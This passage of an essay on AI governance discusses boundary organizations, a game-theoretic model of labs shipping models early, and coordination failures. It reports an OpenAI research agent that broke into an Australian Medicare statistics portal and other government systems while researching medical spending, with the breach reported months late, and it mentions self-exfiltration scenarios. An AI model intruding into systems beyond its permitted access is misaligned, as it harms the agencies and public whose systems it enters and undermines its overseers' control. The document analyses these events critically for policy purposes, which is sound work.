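The AI cases fit the same table. When CAISI told OpenAI about two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, it was giving expert advice to the one company that could fix them. Deciding how dangerous a model must be before a government restricts it is political bargaining, in which developers, institutes and academics offer rival evidence. A body that gives expert advice well may fail at political bargaining because it cannot make the losing side accept the result.

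### Too many demands on one center

Guston's theory gives a boundary organization two principals, each with fairly steady demands. John Parker and Beatrice Crona found a messier situation in *On Being All Things to All People* (2012), which followed a center at Arizona State University that studied water management in the Phoenix area. The center had to satisfy its funder, the National Science Foundation, as well as the university's administrators, the center's own researchers and the region's water managers.

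These groups pulled the center in different directions on four questions:

- whether to work within established disciplines or across them
- whether to do basic or applied research
- whether to take years over a problem or answer it in time for a decision
- whether to choose its own topics or act as a consultant

A water manager may want a forecast before the next budget, while a young researcher needs an article that a leading journal will accept. Both wishes are reasonable, but one study can seldom satisfy both. Parker and Crona concluded that the center they studied could not settle these conflicts permanently. It had to keep renegotiating them, and the more powerful groups had more say in the outcome.

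A boundary organization can fail even if no one group captures it. An AI safety institute's scientists want to publish, the developers want confidentiality, and ministers want something to announce. If the institute partly satisfies each group, its reports may be too vague for researchers and too late for officials. Parker and Crona studied a single center in depth, so they can explain how this kind of failure happens but not how common it is.

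### A record made mostly of successes

Clark and colleagues sought to explain the success of a program that had won CGIAR's Science Award. They chose it partly because its efforts to link knowledge with action were among the most innovative in the world. But studying successes alone can't show which features matter. If successful and failed programs both had farmers on their committees, for example, the farmers' presence would do little to explain the successes. Few researchers have studied enough failures to make this comparison, and failed organizations leave fewer records and fewer staff to interview.

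The people judging the program were not very independent either. Two of the study's seven authors worked at the World Agroforestry Centre, which hosted the program, and a third was Guston. The program also gave the study institutional support. Insiders know things that outsiders would miss, but the Health Effects Institute would not let people who had guided a study for years also review it.

Another weakness is that the principals often decide what counts as success. A funder may be pleased with a body because it delivered its reports on time or never caused embarrassment. By that standard, a captured body could look excellent, since its captor would have no complaints. Measuring salience, credibility and legitimacy partly avoids this problem because it involves asking several groups instead of one. But those groups are still only giving their judgments of the information, and they can trust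 and use a finding that is wrong.

Few researchers have measured what happened after boundary organizations did their work. The CGIAR partnership exists to raise incomes and save forests, but Clark and colleagues evaluated its boundary work mainly by how people regarded the resulting knowledge. Karin Gustafsson and Rolf Lidskog's 2018 review, *Boundary Organizations and Environmental Governance*, found that the concept needed further development and that researchers had paid too little attention to how such organizations perform. Stephen Posner and Christopher Cvitanovic reached a similar view in a 2019 review of attempts to evaluate the impact of people and organizations that link environmental science with policy.

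The best evidence about failure comes from related subjects. The studies of Responsible Care compared members with non-members, and the pollution experiment in Gujarat assigned auditors at random. I know of no comparable studies of boundary organizations. The field's advice about participation and accountability is plausible, but without such studies nobody can say how much difference it makes.

### Two labs deciding whether to ship

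The comparative studies mostly concern people who lack good information. AI developers have an additional problem, which a simple example can illustrate. Suppose two labs each have a model that needs several more months of safety work. Each can hold its model back or ship it now. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for the labs.

| | Lab B holds back | Lab B ships |
|---|---|---|
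| **Lab A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **Lab A ships** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B waits, A gets 4 by shipping and 3 by waiting. If B ships, A gets 2 by shipping and 1 by waiting. So whatever B does, A does better by shipping, and the same is true of B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both ship and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both waited.

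Suppose a regulator imposes a penalty *p* on any lab that ships early. Shipping early then yields 4 − *p* if the rival waits and 2 − *p* if it does not, while holding back yields 3 and 1 in the same cases. If *p* > 1, holding back is better whatever the rival does, so neither lab has to trust the other.

This assumes that the regulator always catches an early release. If it catches only one in four, a lab that cares about its average result will expect to pay a quarter of the penalty, so the penalty has to be above 4. A fine that looks large can therefore be too small if inspection is poor.

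### How long a broken promise stays hidden

Labs can sometimes cooperate without a regulator because they face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose two labs promise not to ship early, and that if either breaks the promise, both will ship early from then on. A lab that cheats gains now but loses later. Whether cheating is worthwhile depends on how soon the rival finds out and how much the lab cares about the future.

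Economists represent the second of these with a discount factor, *d*, between 0 and 1. If *d* is 0.9, a payoff one period from now is worth 90% as much as the same payoff today. Let *k* be the number of periods before the rival discovers the breach. The calculation goes as follows:

1. A lab that keeps its promise gets 3 in every period, which is worth 3/(1 − *d*) in total.
2. A lab that cheats gets 4 for *k* periods and 2 in every period after that. This is worth (4 − 2*d*^*k*)/(1 − *d*).
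3. Keeping the promise is at least as good if 3 ≥ 4 − 2*d*^*k*, which simplifies to *d*^*k* ≥ 1/2.

If the rival discovers the breach after one period, *d* must be at least 0.5. The minimum rises to about 0.79 if discovery takes three periods and about 0.94 if it takes twelve. In each case, a payoff received when the rival discovers the breach must be worth at least half as much as the same payoff today.

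This condition is harder to meet if a lab thinks the contest could soon end. If the lab discounted the future only at an interest rate of 10% a year, money would keep at least half its value for about seven years, so even slow detection would be good enough. But if it also believes there is a 20% chance each month that somebody will gain a decisive lead, its monthly discount factor is at most 0.8. At 0.8, a promise would just survive a three-month delay in detection (0.8³ is about 0.51) but not a four-month delay (about 0.41). The labs most convinced that AI will soon transform the world may therefore be the hardest to hold to a promise.

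### What information, verification and penalties change

*Information* changes what the labs expect from each outcome. Suppose a joint study convinces both labs that it would be disastrous for them if both released early, with each getting 0 instead of 2. Each lab would now rather wait if it expects its rival to release early, but it would still prefer to release early if it expects its rival to wait, because it would still get 4.

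Information helps more if it shows that shipping alone is also unwise. If shipping alone were worth 2.5 instead of 4, each lab would be happy to wait if it was confident the other would too. The problem would then resemble agreeing on a Wi-Fi standard, and a credible exchange of plans might be enough.

*Verification* makes a breach easier to discover, which shortens *k* or raises the chance of a penalty, but it doesn't change the payoffs. *Penalties* directly reduce the gain from shipping. A boundary organization can supply information and sometimes verification, but penalties usually have to come from someone else, such as a regulator, an insurer or a large customer.

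The model includes only the labs' own payoffs and leaves out the public, so a release could be good for both labs and terrible for everyone else. Two labs could also use the same promises to fix prices or hide a shared problem, and this would count as successful cooperation in the model. The model also assumes two equal labs, but a larger group would be harder to monitor, and a lab that is behind may have more reason to take risks.

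It also assumes that nobody makes a false accusation. If cooperation ends forever after one breach, one mistaken report ends it too. Real labs would need a way to investigate reports, forgive breaches and resume cooperation. And labs punish early shipping by shipping early themselves, which makes everyone less safe.

### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI was running an agent internally, without the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to reach private data at one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal that Services Australia runs for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. It reached four Australian government systems in total, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026).

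Ministers later released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages to the Australian parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used them to reconstruct much of the sequence. The other dates come from Bot Mutiny's summary of press reports.

| Date in Australia | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent breaks into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | Apparently nobody |
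| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach while reviewing old agent runs | OpenAI |
| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails an inbox where the public can report security flaws | OpenAI |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | Services Australia finds the email in a daily check | The agency's cybersecurity team |
| 15 September | The team confirms the flaw, and the agency tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency | Services Australia and the directorate |
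| About 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity officials and Australia's AI Safety Institute | Central government |
| 22 September | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details | |
| By 24 September | The government makes the breach public | Everyone |

OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to find the breach and another four to report it. It noticed the breach only while reviewing billions of past agent runs after the Hugging Face incident in July. The company said it had wanted to finish investigating so it could give the agencies a detailed account, but conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Waiting made the report more complete but much less useful, because the flaw was still there when Services Australia checked in September and somebody else could have exploited it in the meantime.

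OpenAI's review found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologized for both the intrusion and its response. Richard Marles, who met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in September while acting prime minister, said Altman had not mentioned the breach. The published timeline does not show whether Altman knew about it then.

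The Australian government was also slow. OpenAI's email offered a briefing and supporting evidence, but Services Australia took 12 days to accept. The AI Safety Institute, the part of the government most likely to understand an agent that had broken in on its own initiative, heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived. By then, officials were worried that OpenAI might announce it before they were ready.

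### Nobody had the job of passing it on

None of the coordinating bodies in the earlier sections had a known duty to tell Australia. Under the Frontier Model Forum's voluntary agreement, information goes to member companies, not governments. Australia belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes, but the network's joint work has mostly been on testing methods. SAFA might one day set rules for reporting incidents, but it had not launched.

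California's SB 53 requires large developers to report certain critical safety incidents to a state office, but its definition of these incidents concentrates on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. Even if the hack met this definition, the report would have gone to California first. The Australian government said in September that it would investigate whether the hack had broken any Australian laws.

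So the warning went from OpenAI's security team to an agency that pays welfare benefits, through an inbox meant for tips from the public. The inbox accounted for only about a day and a half of the three-month delay. A shared rule could have shortened the longer waits by requiring a first report soon after discovery and naming someone in each country to receive it.

The two-lab model fits this episode only partly. OpenAI decided when to report the breach, and its incentives were similar to those in the model. An early report would embarrass the company, while most of the benefit would go to Services Australia and anyone else whose systems had the same flaw. But OpenAI did not decide to break into the portal, so the breach itself was not a broken promise between rivals.

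Publicity served as a penalty for the breach, but only after information about it finally came out. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported the prime minister's criticism of the company. *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* (White) reported that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized to a parliamentary committee and described new measures to control rogue agents. The government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and Information Age says the case strengthened its push for AI safety legislation in 2027.

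### The cryptography findings

A few months later, the public learned of a warning that AI companies had given a government much more willingly. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. In their joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. The weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's newer encryption standards, which NIST designed to withstand quantum computers.

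*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the private conversations began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA) and CAISI that their models were progressing faster than expected on the relevant mathematics. The companies had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause this work, partly for fear that China would steal it. It is unclear whether all of them did. The joint statement announced no pause and argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

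*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week that confused even security experts. On 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on the newer standards, though independent cryptographers considered the attack impractical. On 2 December, the NSA publicly urged organizations to move faster to those same standards, and eight large technology companies supported the call. That day, the NSA and two other government offices also said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Cryptocurrencies fell sharply before the companies and the government coordinated their statements on 5 December.

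The labs had several reasons to be more forthcoming than OpenAI had been with Australia. The weaknesses had always existed, so nobody could blame the labs for them, and finding them showed how capable their models were. The labs' own systems also depended on the encryption. The labs needed the government's help because no lab could persuade the world's banks and hospitals to replace it. They already had regular contacts at the NSA and CAISI, whereas OpenAI had written to a public inbox in Australia.

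The US government could also do the companies more harm. VandeHei reports that the NSA reviews unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. A company that hid an important discovery from such an agency would be taking a serious risk.

The coordination was quick and fairly effective, leading to a public warning and a common plan before any known attack. Anthropic and OpenAI now aim to move their systems to the new standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than planned. But the arrangement was not a boundary organization, because only the companies and one government took part. People in every country use the affected encryption, but the joint statement does not mention telling any other government before the public warning.

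Outsiders also cannot verify that the companies reported "promptly", because the companies are withholding the exact discovery dates. Some secrecy is justified, but the NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, so it could gain from keeping a weakness quiet. Its public push for upgrades is good evidence that it did not simply keep quiet this time, but an agency with both jobs should not be the only one deciding what to disclose. The NSA may soon have more control. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* reports that the agency is considering security clearances for sensitive cryptography research and limits on what commercial AI users can do.

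### Plans for when prevention fails

In both episodes, companies and governments worked out who should tell whom after the problem had appeared. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that this is a general weakness. Developers' safety policies concentrate on preventing harm, with tests that trigger stricter safeguards inside the company. They contain far less about what other companies, infrastructure operators and governments should do if prevention fails. In a crisis, those groups may be discussing how to respond for the first time.

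Mengesha explains the gap in economic terms. Everyone benefits if a company keeps staff and plans ready for an emergency, but the company pays for them. A vague plan also leaves managers more freedom and a better bargaining position with regulators and competitors. So companies will tend to prepare too little, even if they want to avoid a disaster.

Other fields have dealt with parts of this problem. Nuclear authorities classify accidents on a common scale so that they do not argue about terms during one. The International Health Regulations require countries to report certain disease outbreaks to the World Health Organization within 24 hours of assessing them. OpenAI reported the Medicare breach about four weeks after documenting it.

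For AI, Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry:

1. An independent panel with rotating members writes a set of scenarios, including some that cross several fields, such as a cyberattack that disables safety systems in a biology laboratory.
2. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies each file a plan. It states what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they have set aside for it.
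3. A public authority compares the plans and points out gaps, overlaps and conflicts. It can keep sensitive plans confidential.
4. Drills and real incidents show which plans work, and the panel updates the scenarios.

Participants with good plans might get lighter regulation, access to public computing power or an advantage in government contracting. They might also post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act as promised. Mengesha thinks a basic version could start with only a set of scenarios, willing participants, a reviewer and regular exercises.

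### Would filing a plan change what a lab does?

The basic registry would probably have helped in the Medicare case. If OpenAI had filed a plan for an agent breaking into a foreign government's system, and Australia had filed one for receiving the news, a reviewer could have noticed the gap between them. But someone would first have had to think of the scenario. Mengesha's examples include criminals using AI agents and a model copying itself out of a company's control, but not an agent that hacks a ministry while researching health spending. Broad scenarios would therefore be more useful than detailed ones.

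The registry would do less to restrain two labs in a prisoner's dilemma, because each would still gain by shipping first even if it knew that its rival planned to hold back. Mengesha writes that transparency without legal commitment may be enough to improve coordination substantially, and cites experiments by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg in which participants could pay into a common fund to prevent a simulated climate catastrophe. Participants usually raised the amount needed when they knew fairly precisely what it was, but cooperation collapsed when it was very uncertain.

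Those results support sharing *evidence* about where the danger lies at least as much as sharing plans. When people know the precise threshold, each can see that contributing is worthwhile if the others do too, which makes the dilemma more like the Wi-Fi problem. AI researchers cannot yet locate such a threshold. Until they can, the bonds are probably the more important part of Mengesha's proposal, because a large enough bond works like the penalty in the two-lab model. However, companies would resist the bonds more than any other part, and the basic version of the proposal leaves them out.

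Some developers already make conditional promises that have a similar problem. Mengesha notes that Anthropic's policy allows it to lower certain safeguards if a competitor reaches the same level of capability without them. This condition is clear and public, and it may discourage the competitor from proceeding without the safeguards. But if the competitor does so anyway, the policy allows Anthropic to reduce protection just when two dangerous models exist.

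Mengesha does not expect a global registry, since rival states will not readily share their weaknesses, and suggests starting with national registries or an arrangement between close partners such as the US and the UK. Mengesha also acknowledges that companies could influence the choice of scenarios, or file impressive plans that they have no ability or intention to carry out. Nobody has tried the registry, so its benefits are unproven. A drill would at least expose the emptiest plans with little effort. For example, an organizer could email the listed contact in the middle of the night and see how long it takes for someone with authority to reply.
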